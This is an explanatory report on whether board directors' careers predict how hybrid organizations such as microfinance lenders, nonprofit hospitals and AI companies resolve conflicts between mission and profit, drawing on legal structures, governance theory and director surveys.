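# Do directors' professional backgrounds predict how boards handle conflicts between mission and profit?

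## What boards decide when mission and profit conflict

Many organizations exist for a social purpose and fund it, wholly or partly, by selling something. Microfinance institutions make small loans to poor customers at interest. Nonprofit hospitals bill patients and insurers. Work-integration enterprises employ people whom other firms turn away and sell what those workers produce. Management researchers use the term "hybrid organizations" for those that pursue both a social mission and commercial income, which can conflict. The management scholar Julie Battilana counts fair-trade retailers among them, and some artificial intelligence companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, also fit the definition.

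Each of these organizations has a board of directors, a small group with final authority. Directors usually come from careers elsewhere, in banking, medicine, law or charity work. The question is whether those careers predict which one a board will favor when mission and profit conflict.

### A lender's choice

A nonprofit that lends to market traders has to send a loan officer to visit each household, check its income and collect the repayments. This work costs nearly as much for a small loan as for a large one, so small loans cost more per dollar lent. Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2017), in *The Microfinance Business Model*, measured the difference with data on 1,335 lenders from 2005 to 2009. Operating costs were 18 percent of the money lent at the median nongovernmental organization and 11 percent at the median commercial microfinance bank. The average loan at the median bank was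 3.6 times the income per person at the 20th percentile of the country's population, compared with 0.5 times at the median nongovernmental organization.

The nonprofit's board could cut its unit costs by moving toward shopkeepers who want bigger loans, but that would probably leave some of the poorest traders without a lender. It could charge the traders more, but nongovernmental lenders already charged an average of 28 percent a year after inflation, compared with 22 percent at the commercial banks. Or it could keep relying on donors, as most of the industry did. When Cull and colleagues priced donated and cheaply borrowed capital at local market rates, the lenders that covered their costs served only 36 percent of borrowers.

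A director who votes for the commercial option may care just as much about the poor as one who votes against it. In *What Win-Win Lost*, Morduch and Ogden (2024) describe how microfinance experts argued for that option around 2000. The experts said that donor money would never reach more than a small fraction of poor households, so lenders had to attract commercial capital, which required charging rates that covered their costs. Morduch and Ogden think this argument was factually wrong, since few lenders became fully profitable and high rates drove customers away. But the dispute was about facts as well as values, and directors with different training could disagree in good faith.

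Funders can force a lender to choose between mission and profit. *A Model of Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (2008) describes a lender that divides scarce funds between the very poor and the less poor. In the model's first stage, donors share the lender's aim of reducing poverty. A profit-seeking funder then offers money on competitive terms. Lending to the poorest earns less, so the lender has to consider shifting some of its money to larger loans.

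This report uses "mission drift" to mean a lasting shift in an organization's conduct away from its stated mission, usually toward revenue. Most researchers would call such a shift mission drift, but the literature uses the term more loosely. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, complain that the term remains poorly defined, and they define it as a break that outsiders perceive between what an organization does and what they took it to be. In their account, drift sometimes helps, because an organization that never departs from its old pattern may fail to adapt. Wolf and Mair (2019), in *Purpose, Commitment and Coordination Around Small Wins*, add that hybrids can also drift toward social aims they cannot afford. A definition based on conduct at least lets researchers use measures such as average loan size, though that figure also rises when existing clients repay their loans and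 move on to bigger ones.

An organization's route to mission drift depends on how it earns its money. Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, distinguish integrated from differentiated hybrids. The lender is an integrated hybrid because its customers are the people it wants to help, so one activity serves both aims. A differentiated hybrid sells to one group and spends the proceeds on another. According to Maretich's summary in *How Social Enterprises Can Protect Mission and Deliver Profit*, a differentiated hybrid can underfund its mission by putting the surplus back into the business, while an integrated one can succeed commercially with a product that doesn't reach the intended clients or is too expensive for them.

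Ebrahim and colleagues treat the governance of hybrids as a problem of accountability. A hybrid's leaders answer for both social and financial performance, and they answer to several parties who want different things. Ebrahim and colleagues give the board a central role in ranking and reconciling these demands. Investors can press harder than beneficiaries because an unhappy investor can withdraw their money, while beneficiaries, as Wolf and Mair point out, often have nowhere else to go. Organizations also find economic goals easier to stick to because they are easier to measure, according to IESE Business School's *How to stay true to social goals under economic pressures* (2014). For example, a board that reads a full set of accounts every quarter but an impact report only once a year will learn of a financial problem sooner than a social one.

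### What reaches the board

A board hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It approves the strategy, the annual budget and large borrowings. It also has to approve a merger, a sale of the organization or a change to the charter, and members or shareholders often have to vote on these too. Managers make most of the other decisions, such as choosing staff, setting prices within the budget and deciding who gets a loan.

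The nonprofit lender's directors will therefore probably vote on a growth target, a minimum loan size or a bonus plan for loan officers, but never on whether to drop poor clients. The client list will change as managers carry out the decision. This makes a board's influence hard to trace. Average loan size reflects the directors' votes, but also the managers' habits and the local market, and managers usually write the papers the directors work from.

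A few decisions put the whole conflict in front of the board at once. One is dismissing a chief executive, as OpenAI's governing nonprofit board did when it removed Sam Altman in November 2023, though he returned soon after. Another is selling shares to the public. Compartamos, a Mexican lender, began in 1990 on grants, and its early funders included CGAP, a consortium of microfinance donors. In April 2007 investors bought 30 percent of Compartamos in a public offering, and the share price rose 22 percent on the first day. Such events are rare for any single organization, so statistical studies mostly use gradual measures like loan size, and the dramatic votes appear in case studies.

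### Whom directors answer to

The legal form of a hybrid settles whom its directors serve and who can take them to court. In the United States the usual position is this:

| Legal form | Whom directors owe duties to | Who can enforce them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit | The organization and its charitable purpose | The state attorney general; in some states fellow directors or voting members |
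| Nonprofit that controls a company | The parent's directors: the nonprofit and its purpose. The company's directors: the company and its owners | The attorney general for the parent; the parent and any other investors for the company |
| Cooperative | The cooperative and its members, who are its customers, workers or suppliers | The members, by electing directors (commonly one vote each) and by suing |
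| Public benefit corporation | The corporation and its stockholders, with a duty to balance other interests | Stockholders above a minimum holding |

Outside cooperatives, the people a mission is meant to serve can rarely sue. They depend on an attorney general who has many other charities to watch, or on investors who are more likely to complain about money.

The public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public benefit, is the newest of these forms, and several AI companies use it or a similar form. Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, introduced its version in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific benefit named in the charter. The statute does not assign weights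 to these interests. Directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. To sue to enforce the balance, plaintiffs must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A director meets the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it.

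The Delaware Court of Chancery issued the first court ruling on these duties on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The case involved MPower Financing, which focuses on loans to international students, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Early in 2025, the company was running short of cash and risked breaching the terms of its debt. Two existing lenders offered a $20 million rescue, according to *Delaware Chancery* (2026), a note on TheCorporateCounsel.net. In return, their stake would grow from about 25 percent of the stock to nearly 85 percent. A committee of independent directors hired advisers, looked for other offers and accepted the lenders' offer. Other stockholders then sued.

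In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that this duty does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation, because it contradicts their duty to balance. It then dismissed the case. Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that the plaintiffs conceded the committee was disinterested and challenged only its search for a better price, not how it had weighed the other interests, including students'. The court left open whether it might examine such a sale more strictly in another case.

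So the law permits a wide range of decisions. A disinterested, well-informed board could have accepted MPower's rescue or, within reason, rejected it, and a court would probably have let either decision stand. Directors' careers are worth studying because of this latitude, since their backgrounds would have little influence if the law dictated the decision.

### Background, and what comes with it

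Professional background here means the occupation, industry and training a director had before joining the board. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Julie Battilana, Anne-Claire Pache and Chloe Lemmel-Hay roughly divide directors of hybrids into a social group, who worked mainly in nonprofits or public service, and a commercial group, who worked mainly in companies or trained in business. They recommend that a board have both. Some directors are hard to classify, such as a former banker who has run a charity for fifteen years, and researchers who code such a person differently may get different results.

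A bigger difficulty is that directors' careers are correlated with other influences on their votes. A venture capitalist on the board of a social enterprise has a background in finance, but may also hold shares (a financial stake), may sit there because an investment contract gives the fund a seat (appointing power, the legal right to elect, replace or remove directors), and may believe that markets help the poor more than charity does (values). If the director votes for higher prices, any of the four could be the reason. Researchers who record only the director's career will attribute the effects of all four to it.

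The MPower case shows how a financial stake, the power to appoint directors and a professional background can occur together. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that one of the two investors had two designees on the company's board. The board handed the negotiation to an independent committee, which addressed the stake and the appointing power but not professional background, since independent directors can also come from finance. Delaware law is fairly relaxed even about stakes, as owning stock in a public benefit corporation does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing mission and profit.

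Some organizations deliberately separate the power to appoint directors from financial stake. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes one such structure, which the three helped to draft. Its trustees hold shares that carry a very small financial claim and the right, phased in over time, to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. The trustees choose their own successors, much as hospital boards do. Arrangements like this are useful to researchers because they make it easier to study the effects of appointing power and financial stake separately.

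### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Directors' backgrounds matter" can mean that backgrounds correlate with outcomes, for example, that lenders with more bankers on the board make larger loans. It can mean that backgrounds cause outcomes, so that loans would grow if a banker took a seat that a social worker would otherwise have filled. Or it can mean that backgrounds forecast outcomes, so that an outsider can predict the board's conduct better by reading today's list of directors, and early enough to act.

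Directors' backgrounds could correlate with a board's decisions without causing them. A lender that has already decided to seek richer clients may recruit a banker to help, which is a selection effect. The banker's arrival might still be a good predictor of the change in lending, provided it comes well before the change. New directors may also decide a vote that outsiders had no chance to predict, as when half a board is replaced in the week of a sale. To be useful, a forecast based on directors' backgrounds must also be more accurate than one based on the accounts, the sources of funding and who appoints the directors.

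### Reading the statistics

Most of the numerical evidence comes from regressions on panel data. Panel data follow the same organizations over several years, so 200 lenders over ten years give 2,000 observations. A regression finds the formula that best fits them, for example:

*average loan = starting level of this lender + b × share of directors from finance + c × other factors + error*

Suppose *b* is 0.4, with loan size measured as a percentage of local income per person and finance directors as a percentage of board seats. Then a board with ten percentage points more finance directors is associated with an average loan four percentage points larger, if the other listed factors are equal. The researcher also reports a margin of error, and if the range around 0.4 includes zero, the data are compatible with no relationship.

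The "other factors" are control variables. Larger lenders may have both more bankers on the board and bigger loans, so the researcher adds size to the formula and in effect compares lenders of similar size. In their regression on interest rates, Cull and colleagues controlled for region, age, total assets and type of ownership. The separate starting level for each lender, which statisticians call a fixed effect, also removes the influence of anything about a lender that never changes, such as its country. Estimating it requires repeated observations of each lender. Cull and colleagues could not follow subsidies over time because they could calculate them for only one or two years for most lenders. A fixed effect also can't rule out that a lender changed its plans and, as a result, both appointed a banker and made bigger loans.

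A correlation between interest rates and profit can mislead a board, even after controls. Cull and colleagues note that, in regressions with controls, lenders that charge more tend to be more profitable, so a board might conclude that raising rates raises profit. SafeSave, a lender in the poor neighborhoods of Dhaka, raised its monthly rate in older branches from 2 to 3 percent to match its newer ones. Morduch and Ogden recount how Dehejia and colleagues compared the change in the older branches with the trend in the newer ones, where the rate had stayed at 3 percent. Borrowing eventually fell by more than half, and net revenue dipped. This is only one lender, but its board would have been wrong to expect the increase to raise profit.

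When researchers cannot run an experiment, they sometimes look for an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the outcome only by changing who sits on the board. Suppose some lenders have their headquarters in towns with many retired bankers. The share of finance directors on their boards is 20 percentage points higher than at other lenders, and their average loans are 6 points larger. Dividing 6 by 20 gives an estimated effect of 0.3 points for each percentage point of finance directors. The estimate is valid only if the retired bankers affect loans through the board alone. That is probably not true here, because a town full of retired bankers is likely to have richer borrowers too. Researchers cannot fully test this condition with data, so readers have to judge the argument for it. The instrument must also have a large effect on the board's makeup. If it shifted the share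 of finance directors by one point instead of 20, a small error in that figure would greatly change the estimate.

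## Why a director's career might matter, and why it might only seem to

Even a reliable correlation between having directors from finance and making larger loans would need an explanation. Researchers have proposed several ways a career could shape a director's decisions, and they don't all predict the same effect. One implies that a banker on the board could help a nonprofit lender keep lending to its poorest clients.

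### Seeing a problem through experience

The best-known argument that leaders' backgrounds matter is upper echelons theory. *Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984) proposed that managers' backgrounds partly predict what their organizations do and how well they perform. A strategic decision involves more information than anyone can absorb, so leaders have to simplify. According to Newcastle University's *Upper Echelons Theory*, a review of the field, experience affects which parts of a situation leaders look at, what they notice there, and how they interpret it.

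Suppose a microfinance lender's costs have risen. A former banker on the board might notice that the smallest loans cost the most and conclude that prices are too low. A former social worker might notice that the poorest clients are repaying late and conclude that the repayment schedule doesn't suit people with irregular incomes.

Researchers can rarely give directors psychological tests, so they use careers as a rough substitute. In a 1958 experiment, Dearborn and Simon found that executives interpreted a complicated business case in terms of their own departments. But Jensen and Zajac (2004), in *Corporate Elites and Corporate Strategy*, note that more recent studies found only weak links between executives' careers and their perceptions, although they found strong links between careers and company strategy. The theory that careers affect strategy by shaping perception does not easily explain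 this pattern.

Leaders' backgrounds predict strategy better where leaders have more freedom to act, as they do in the computer industry compared with natural gas. Directors of a public benefit corporation have a lot of legal freedom, though funders may leave them less in practice. Leaders also seem to rely more on experience when they are short of time, as part-time directors usually are. *Managerial Style and Attention*, by Dessein and Santos, shows in a theoretical model that small differences in expertise can lead to very different conduct in complex environments, because managers concentrate on what they already know.

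Upper echelons theory predicts that adding a director with a finance background to a mission-led board will shift its decisions toward commercial options, mainly where the facts are ambiguous. The effect should shrink if the board gets information about clients as often and in as much detail as it gets financial accounts.

But Hambrick and Mason wrote about managers, whose job differs from a director's. Jensen and Zajac compared the two roles in a random sample of 200 Fortune 500 companies from 1985 to 1995. They classed someone as having a finance background if that person had spent at least five more years in finance, accounting or law than in other functions. Companies whose chief executive had a finance background spent about $103 million a year more on acquisitions. Each additional person with a finance background among the other directors was associated with about $53 million less.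 When Jensen and Zajac counted chief executives and other directors together, each person with a finance background was associated with roughly $40 million less, which hid the opposite result for chief executives.

A banker with one board seat may not behave like a banker running the organization. One proposed explanation is that a chief executive gains pay and prestige from running a bigger company, while other directors are supposed to protect the shareholders. However, the study's figures may partly reflect which companies choose finance people, and its sample covered only directors who were business executives.

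### What a profession teaches

Sociologists use the term "institutional logic" for a set of goals and habits of judgment that a profession or field teaches its members. In this account, a banker learns to treat a loan that doesn't cover its costs as a mistake, while a social worker learns to treat turning away a poor client as a failure, so the two could agree on all the facts and still disagree about what counts as a good decision. Jensen and Zajac describe one version of the financial logic, in which people from finance tend to see a company as a collection of assets that earn returns and need not be in the same line of business. A director who thinks this way may see lending in remote villages as an asset with a poor return.

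If professional logics drive decisions, a finance director will favor the commercial option even with excellent information about clients, so better impact reports will change little. The board should also argue more, since its members disagree about goals. The effect should be weaker for a former banker who has run a charity for fifteen years and has had time to pick up other habits.

People also choose their professions partly because the work suits values they already hold. Directors from finance might therefore vote differently from directors from social work even if their training hadn't changed how they think. This matters to a charity wondering whether a finance course would change its directors' thinking, though not to an outsider who only wants to forecast the vote.

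### What a banker can bring

In the resource view, directors matter because they supply skills, contacts and credibility. Hillman, Cannella and Paetzold (2000) argue in *The Resource Dependence Role of Corporate Directors* that the usual division of directors into insiders and outsiders doesn't capture this role well.

If the nonprofit lender has borrowed in dollars while its clients repay in local currency, a former banker on the board may spot the danger and renegotiate the debt before a fall in the currency makes the lender insolvent. The lender can then go on serving market traders, whereas a board without a banker might have had to sell the organization or drop the clients who cost the most to serve. So the resource view predicts that a director with a finance background will improve the lender's access to credit and its chances of survival, but average loan size could rise or fall.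 It also predicts that the first banker to join the board will help more than the third.

*The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) reviews the evidence from listed companies. Güner and colleagues found signs that adding commercial bankers to a board made it easier for a company to borrow. But the companies that took most advantage of this had good credit and poor investment opportunities, so the extra money may have benefited the banks more than the borrowers. A hybrid with better access to credit could use it to make more small loans or to pursue richer clients. The survey excludes nonprofits and financial institutions, so its findings are only a rough guide to microfinance lenders.

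### Incentives, appointing power and information

Two directors with the same banking background may vote for different reasons. Adams and colleagues cite two studies of companies with a director who works for a bank that lends to them. These companies carried less debt overall, perhaps because the directors discouraged new borrowing that would put their own bank's loan at risk, an incentive a retired banker would not have.

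The power to appoint directors can affect a board even after those directors leave. Venture capitalists often negotiate control rights when they invest in a young company. Baker and Gompers found that boards backed by reputable venture capitalists remained stronger relative to the chief executive after the investors had sold their shares and left. The investors' professional judgment can't directly explain this, since they were no longer on the board. In Germany, Gorton and Schmid compared companies where employee representatives held half the supervisory board seats with companies where they held a third. The companies with equal representation had higher payrolls and traded at a 31 percent discount to the others. Employee representatives differ from other directors in whom they answer to as well as in their careers.

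Directors also depend on managers for information. Ravina and Sapienza found that outside directors made unusually high profits when trading their own companies' shares, but insiders made more, which suggests the outsiders knew less. Adams and Ferreira built a model in which the chief executive decides whether to tell the board about a project. A well-informed board gives better advice but is also more likely to overrule the chief executive, so the chief executive keeps quiet if the board is too independent. By the same reasoning, a director known for blocking commercial projects might hear about them late, and would then have less influence than their convictions suggest.

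### One vote in seven

Suppose a seven-seat board is voting on a minimum loan size that would exclude the poorest clients, and all its finance directors support it while everyone else opposes it. With three finance directors, the proposal fails 4-3, but if a fourth replaces an opponent, it passes 4-3. With two finance directors, it fails 5-2, and if a third replaces an opponent, it still fails, 4-3. Both changes raise finance directors' share of seats by about 14 percentage points, but only the first changes the outcome. A regression that assumes a constant effect per percentage point would estimate an average effect that is wrong for both boards.

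The new director decides the outcome only if the other six split 3-3. If each of the six votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of a tie is 31 percent. If each has only a 20 percent chance of supporting the proposal, the chance of a tie falls to 8 percent. A single commercial appointment should therefore matter much less on a firmly mission-led board than on a divided one.

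Real directors talk to each other before they vote, which can increase or reduce a newcomer's influence. A persuasive banker may win over several colleagues, but in Warther's model, a director who criticizes management risks losing their seat if the majority disagrees, so a lone dissenter may keep quiet. Boards can also compromise on decisions that involve a number, and if they did so by averaging their members' preferences, the effect of the share of seats would be linear after all. For example, if this board replaced a director who wanted loans of 50 percent of local income per person with one who wanted 120 percent, the average would rise by a seventh of the difference, or ten percentage points.

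### Who chose the banker?

The most serious objection to all of these arguments is that whoever chose the directors probably had reasons for choosing them. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models the choice as a bargain between the chief executive and the existing directors. The directors use the company's results to revise their opinion of the chief executive's ability. If the results are bad, they can hire someone else. If the results are good, the chief executive is hard to replace and can ask for higher pay or for friendlier directors when seats fall vacant. Extra pay is a direct cost, while a slightly friendlier board seems to the directors to do very little harm, so they give more ground on vacancies than on pay, and successful chief executives end up with boards that monitor them less.

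The model concerns independence from the chief executive, but the same bargaining could also affect which professions are represented on the board. A chief executive who has made a microfinance lender profitable can more easily ask for a banker as a director. If the average loan then keeps growing, the cause may be what the chief executive was already doing rather than the banker's influence.

Companies also appoint people to meet needs they already have. Agrawal and Knoeber found that companies that depended more on government decisions were more likely to appoint directors with backgrounds in law and politics. These appointments were presumably a response to that dependence, not its cause. *Affiliated Directors*, a study of large American corporations, concluded that companies appoint directors with business ties to serve specific strategic needs. It found no systematic relation between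 the type of director and the company's performance.

Selection alone can produce a strong correlation. Suppose 100 of 200 nonprofit lenders are about to turn commercial, and 80 percent of them appoint a banker to the board first. Of the 100 that will stay nonprofit, 40 percent appoint one. Suppose also that the bankers have no influence on what the lenders do. Of the 120 lenders with a new banker, 80 (67 percent) turn commercial, compared with 20 (25 percent) of the 80 lenders without one, a gap of 42 percentage points.

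For an outsider, the appointment raises the probability of a commercial turn from 50 to 67 percent. If only 10 percent of lenders were about to turn commercial, it would raise the probability to 18 percent. Someone who had already seen the lender's plans would learn nothing from the appointment. For the same reason, a financier's arrival on OpenAI's board would not by itself show that financiers had changed the company's course.

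Selection can also hide a real effect. A lender whose donors are worried about mission drift may appoint a social worker to reassure them. If the social worker slows the drift without stopping it, the data will show loans getting larger after the appointment.

Selection doesn't rule out influence, either. In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) studied what companies did after their chief executives left. When the departure was unrelated to the company's situation, the company's policies changed no more than usual. When the two were related, the changes were unusually large, especially if the company had a deep pool of candidates. Fee and colleagues think boards may anticipate a new chief executive's style and choose accordingly. A hybrid's board might similarly recruit a banker because it wants to become more commercial and couldn't do so without one.

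### Telling influence from selection

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If a lender raised its loan officers' targets a year before a banker joined its board, the banker probably didn't cause the change. If the targets rose after the banker joined, the timing is weaker evidence that the banker caused it, because the lender may have already planned the change and kept it private until then. Timing helps even less with a new community bank, whose founders may choose its directors and its strategy together.

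Appointments that nobody made for strategic reasons, such as those that follow a director's death or a new law on who may serve, are more informative. If bankers influence lending, loan size should respond to these appointments too, whereas selection alone gives no reason to expect a response. If loans shrink again after the bankers leave, while the chief executive, the funders and the local market stay the same, the bankers were probably having some effect.

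If directors matter mainly through their votes, a lender's conduct should change most when finance directors gain a majority, and much less when they go from one seat to two. But a lender that has already decided to turn commercial might appoint a majority of bankers, so a sharp change at that point wouldn't prove that their votes caused it. Minutes that record who proposed a change, who opposed it and whether anyone switched sides would be better evidence, but few boards publish them.

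A researcher could separate the effect of directors' careers from that of appointing power by following one investment fund that has the right to name a director at several hybrids. Suppose the fund sends former bankers to some and former charity managers to others. If the hybrids then behave alike, the fund's power probably matters more than its directors' careers, but if they behave differently, the researcher still has to ask why the fund made those choices.

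## Surveys and experiments: what directors say they would do

Some researchers have asked directors what they would do in hypothetical cases. For *Shareholders and Stakeholders*, Adams, Licht and Sagiv (2011) put such cases to the directors of every listed company in Sweden. They thought it would be nearly impossible to study real decisions, because minutes rarely record individual votes and companies face their dilemmas in different circumstances.

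Swedish listed companies are not hybrids. Swedish law assumes that a company exists to make profits for its shareholders unless its articles state another purpose, whereas a nonprofit lender's charter may commit it to serving the poor. But choosing between shareholders and workers resembles choosing between profit and mission, and nobody seems to have surveyed the boards of hybrids on this scale.

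### The Swedish survey

Adams and colleagues wrote to all the resident directors, chief executives and deputy chief executives of the 288 companies publicly traded in Sweden in 2005. They heard back from 502 of 1,372 directors (36.6 percent) and 126 of 424 chief executives and deputies (29.7 percent). Those are high rates for people in such jobs. Replies came from 252 of the companies.

Respondents began with a 40-item questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures how much weight a person gives to each of ten values. Four of them turned out to matter most:

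- power, meaning status and control over people and resources
- achievement, meaning success by society's standards
- self-direction, meaning independent thought and action
- universalism, meaning concern for the welfare of all people and of nature

Respondents then read five vignettes. Four came from real lawsuits. One was against Henry Ford, who wanted to spend his company's surplus on cheaper cars instead of dividends, and another was against the owner of the Chicago Cubs, who refused to install lights for night games partly to spare the neighborhood. The courts had sided with shareholders in some cases and against them in others, so respondents could not simply look for the correct answer.

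In a 2010 draft by Adams and colleagues, one vignette describes "Corporation D", a loss-making media company with obsolete technology and an aging workforce. It can avoid further losses only by closing. After it pays its creditors and the legally required severance, a substantial sum will remain. Respondents imagine they are directors and rate two proposals on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One would pay all the remaining money to the shareholders, and the other would give half of it to the workers in proportion to their years of service. In the real case behind the vignette, a British newspaper company wanted to pay its former employees £1 million more than it owed them, and a court held that the payment was illegal.

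A director's "shareholderism" is the average of eight scores from four vignettes, and it runs from 1 to 6. A director who moderately agrees with paying the shareholders scores 5. Slightly disagreeing with paying the workers scores 3, which the researchers flip to 4 so that a higher number always favors shareholders. The Swedish average was 4.19.

Adams and colleagues dropped the fifth vignette, about creditors, because answers to it didn't correlate with answers to the others. The remaining four form an index with a reliability of 0.77, where 1 is perfect consistency. Directors who favored shareholders over workers also tended to favor them over customers and neighbors, so the index seems to capture a general attitude.

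### Values, and who gave the director the seat

Directors who cared more about power, achievement and self-direction were more pro-shareholder, and those who cared more about universalism were less so. The four values together explained 21 percent of the variation in the index. Adams and colleagues then added whether the director represented employees, which raised the figure to 37 percent. Adding sex, age, being a chief executive, years on the board and number of board seats raised it to 41 percent.

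Swedish unions can appoint two directors in companies with more than 25 employees and three in those with more than 1,000, though never a majority. The study understates the importance of this role because the researchers added directors' values to the analysis first. Employee representatives hold different values from other directors, so any variation that both the role and the values could explain was attributed to the values. On its own, being an employee representative has a correlation of −0.54 with the index and explains 29 percent of the variation in directors' answers, more than the four values explain together.

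With the results converted into points on the six-point index, an employee representative scored about 1.0 lower than a regular director with the same values, sex, age and experience. Men scored about 0.4 higher than women. Scores were about 0.1 higher for each extra board seat, and for each increase of one standard deviation (a typical gap from the average) in the power score. Neither chief executives nor directors who owned shares in a company on whose board they sat clearly differed from regular directors once the researchers allowed for the other variables. However, the data recorded only whether directors owned such shares, not how many.

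A forecaster who used all of these variables would still make large errors, typically about 0.73 points, compared with 0.95 points for someone who guessed the average for every director.

### Why employee representatives often side with shareholders

The table shows average agreement with each proposal, on a scale from 1 to 6, and a pattern not visible in the one-point gap. Where regular directors and chief executives differ slightly, it gives both figures.

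| Conflict | Employee representatives: for shareholders / for the others | Regular directors and chief executives: for shareholders / for the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders or workers | 2.63 / 4.80 | 5.09–5.17 / 2.28–2.32 |
| Shareholders or the community | 4.35 / 2.85 | 5.07–5.17 / 2.04–2.11 |
| Shareholders or consumers | 3.22 / 2.91 | 4.45–4.64 / 1.76–1.82 |
| Statement of philosophy for the website | 2.41 / 4.64 | 2.98–3.01 / 3.81–3.91 |

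Employee representatives strongly favored Corporation D's workers. But they wanted a recreation center to open for longer hours even though this would hurt the neighborhood, and they slightly preferred paying dividends to cutting prices for consumers. Adams and colleagues had expected that belonging to both labor and the corporate elite would make these directors more sympathetic to outsiders in general. The employee representatives were more sympathetic than other directors, but usually not enough to side with the outsiders.

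This might be partly because employee representatives owe the same legal duties to the company as other directors. Their values also vary, and values were related to their answers about as strongly as to other directors' answers. And a profitable company can presumably pay its workers better, so workers may side with shareholders in a dispute with customers or neighbors. A hybrid should therefore be careful about assuming whom a director will protect. A doctor on a hospital's board might defend the medical staff's budget but still vote to close a clinic in a poor district.

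Most employee representatives have probably not come up through management or finance, but they also owe their seats to a union, so the survey can't separate the effects of career and union ties. Studies of worker directors in German companies have the same problem. Adams and colleagues checked whether the representatives were just repeating a union line by adding the average values of all representatives in the same industry to their analysis. Those averages didn't predict directors' answers, while the director's own values still did.

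The last row of the table shows that all three groups preferred a website statement that promised to serve many interests over one that put shareholders first. This included the regular directors and chief executives, who had just favored shareholders in every concrete case. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, wrote the two statements for an earlier study. Both are flattering, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing with the broader one. A director's published support for a mission may be similarly weak evidence of how that director would decide a concrete case.

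### Directors from 55 countries

Adams and Licht (2025), in *Shareholderism around the World*, repeated the survey by email in 23 countries. They replaced the creditor vignette with one about a debt-funded buyout. The new vignette fitted the other four, so they could use all ten answers. They contacted 80,800 directors and received 1,109 responses from people who had grown up in 55 countries. The main analyses use just over 900 of these responses.

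That is a response rate of about 1.4 percent, and the few who replied may be unusual. Adams and Licht found that response rates had little to do with a country's law, culture or income, and dropping various countries did not change the results much. But they had no personal information on the people who ignored the email, so they couldn't check, for example, whether directors with strong opinions were more likely to answer. The best reassurance is that the four values pointed in the same directions as in Sweden, where the response rate was far higher.

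The results for sex and age were inconsistent across samples. In Sweden, men and younger directors were more pro-shareholder. In the international sample, women scored about 0.2 points more pro-shareholder than men, and older directors scored higher than younger ones, according to the online appendix by Adams and Licht. The difference between men and women became too uncertain to rely on when the researchers compared directors who had grown up in the same country and served in the same country. One possible reason is that women who reach boards in countries with high barriers to their careers are an unusual group. Companies could not rely on this evidence to predict that appointing women would make a board less pro-shareholder.

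Executives of the company scored 0.14 points higher than other directors. Expatriates, who had grown up outside the company's home country, scored 0.16 points lower, though the gap halved and became uncertain after controls for culture and law. Scores did not differ clearly between countries whose legal systems came from English common law and those whose systems came from continental civil law.

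All these effects are small. In a sample of 921 directors, values, sex, age, executive status and expatriate status together explained only about 11 percent of the variation, enough to reduce a forecaster's typical error by about 5 percent. Values accounted for more than half of the small amount of variation that Adams and Licht's fuller models explained, which supports their claim that values matter more than demographic traits.

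### Nobody asked about careers

In *Shareholderism Around the World*, a summary of their findings for a general audience on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Adams and Licht dispute the assumption that demographic traits or legal duties alone predict how directors treat stakeholders other than shareholders. They think requiring boards to include people with certain observable characteristics may achieve little. But they also recommend paying attention to expatriate experience, which is observable, so their argument still allows that outsiders can learn something from a director's biography.

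More importantly, neither survey tested professional background. This is what they did test:

| Characteristic | Sweden | 23 countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee representative | Much less pro-shareholder | Not tested |
| Chief executive (Sweden) or any executive (23 countries) | No clear difference | More pro-shareholder |
| Sex | Men more pro-shareholder | Women more pro-shareholder in most analyses |
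| Age | Younger directors more pro-shareholder | Older directors more pro-shareholder |
| Years on the board, number of board seats | More pro-shareholder with more of either | Not tested |
| Owning shares | No clear difference | Not tested |
| Growing up abroad | Not tested | Less pro-shareholder in most analyses |
| Earlier occupation, industry or training | Not tested | Not tested |

Adams and Licht's analysis of 397 people included no direct measure of career, but it did include the industry of the company on whose board each director sat. Directors of technology companies scored 0.20 points higher than those outside technology, finance and mining. Directors of financial companies scored 0.13 points higher than the same group, but this difference was well within the margin of error. Industry is also an imperfect guide to a director's career, since a bank's board may include lawyers and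 retired politicians, and a former banker may sit on the board of a mining company.

Careers might still predict shareholderism indirectly, through their link to values. Adams and Licht cite an earlier study which found that people who work in banking and engineering place more weight on power, achievement and self-direction. But an indirect correlation is weaker than the correlations that produce it. Suppose a career in finance has a correlation of 0.3 with the power score, which in Sweden had a correlation of 0.35 with shareholderism. If that were the only connection, a finance career would have a correlation of about 0.1 with shareholderism and would explain roughly 1 percent of the variation. A career could also matter in other ways, and a survey that asked about careers could find a larger effect.

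In *Shareholders and Stakeholders around the World*, an earlier version of the international study, Licht and Adams (2019) ask whether companies should screen nominees by their values as well as by education and experience, though they advise caution. An organization could ask its nominees to fill in a questionnaire about their values. Outsiders usually can't, so anyone judging the directors of an AI lab would have to infer their values from their careers and public statements.

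### Bankers who think about banking

Surveys like these can't show whether a profession changes people or attracts a certain type of person. In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Michel Maréchal, an economist at the University of Zurich, called this the key question about the ethics of finance.

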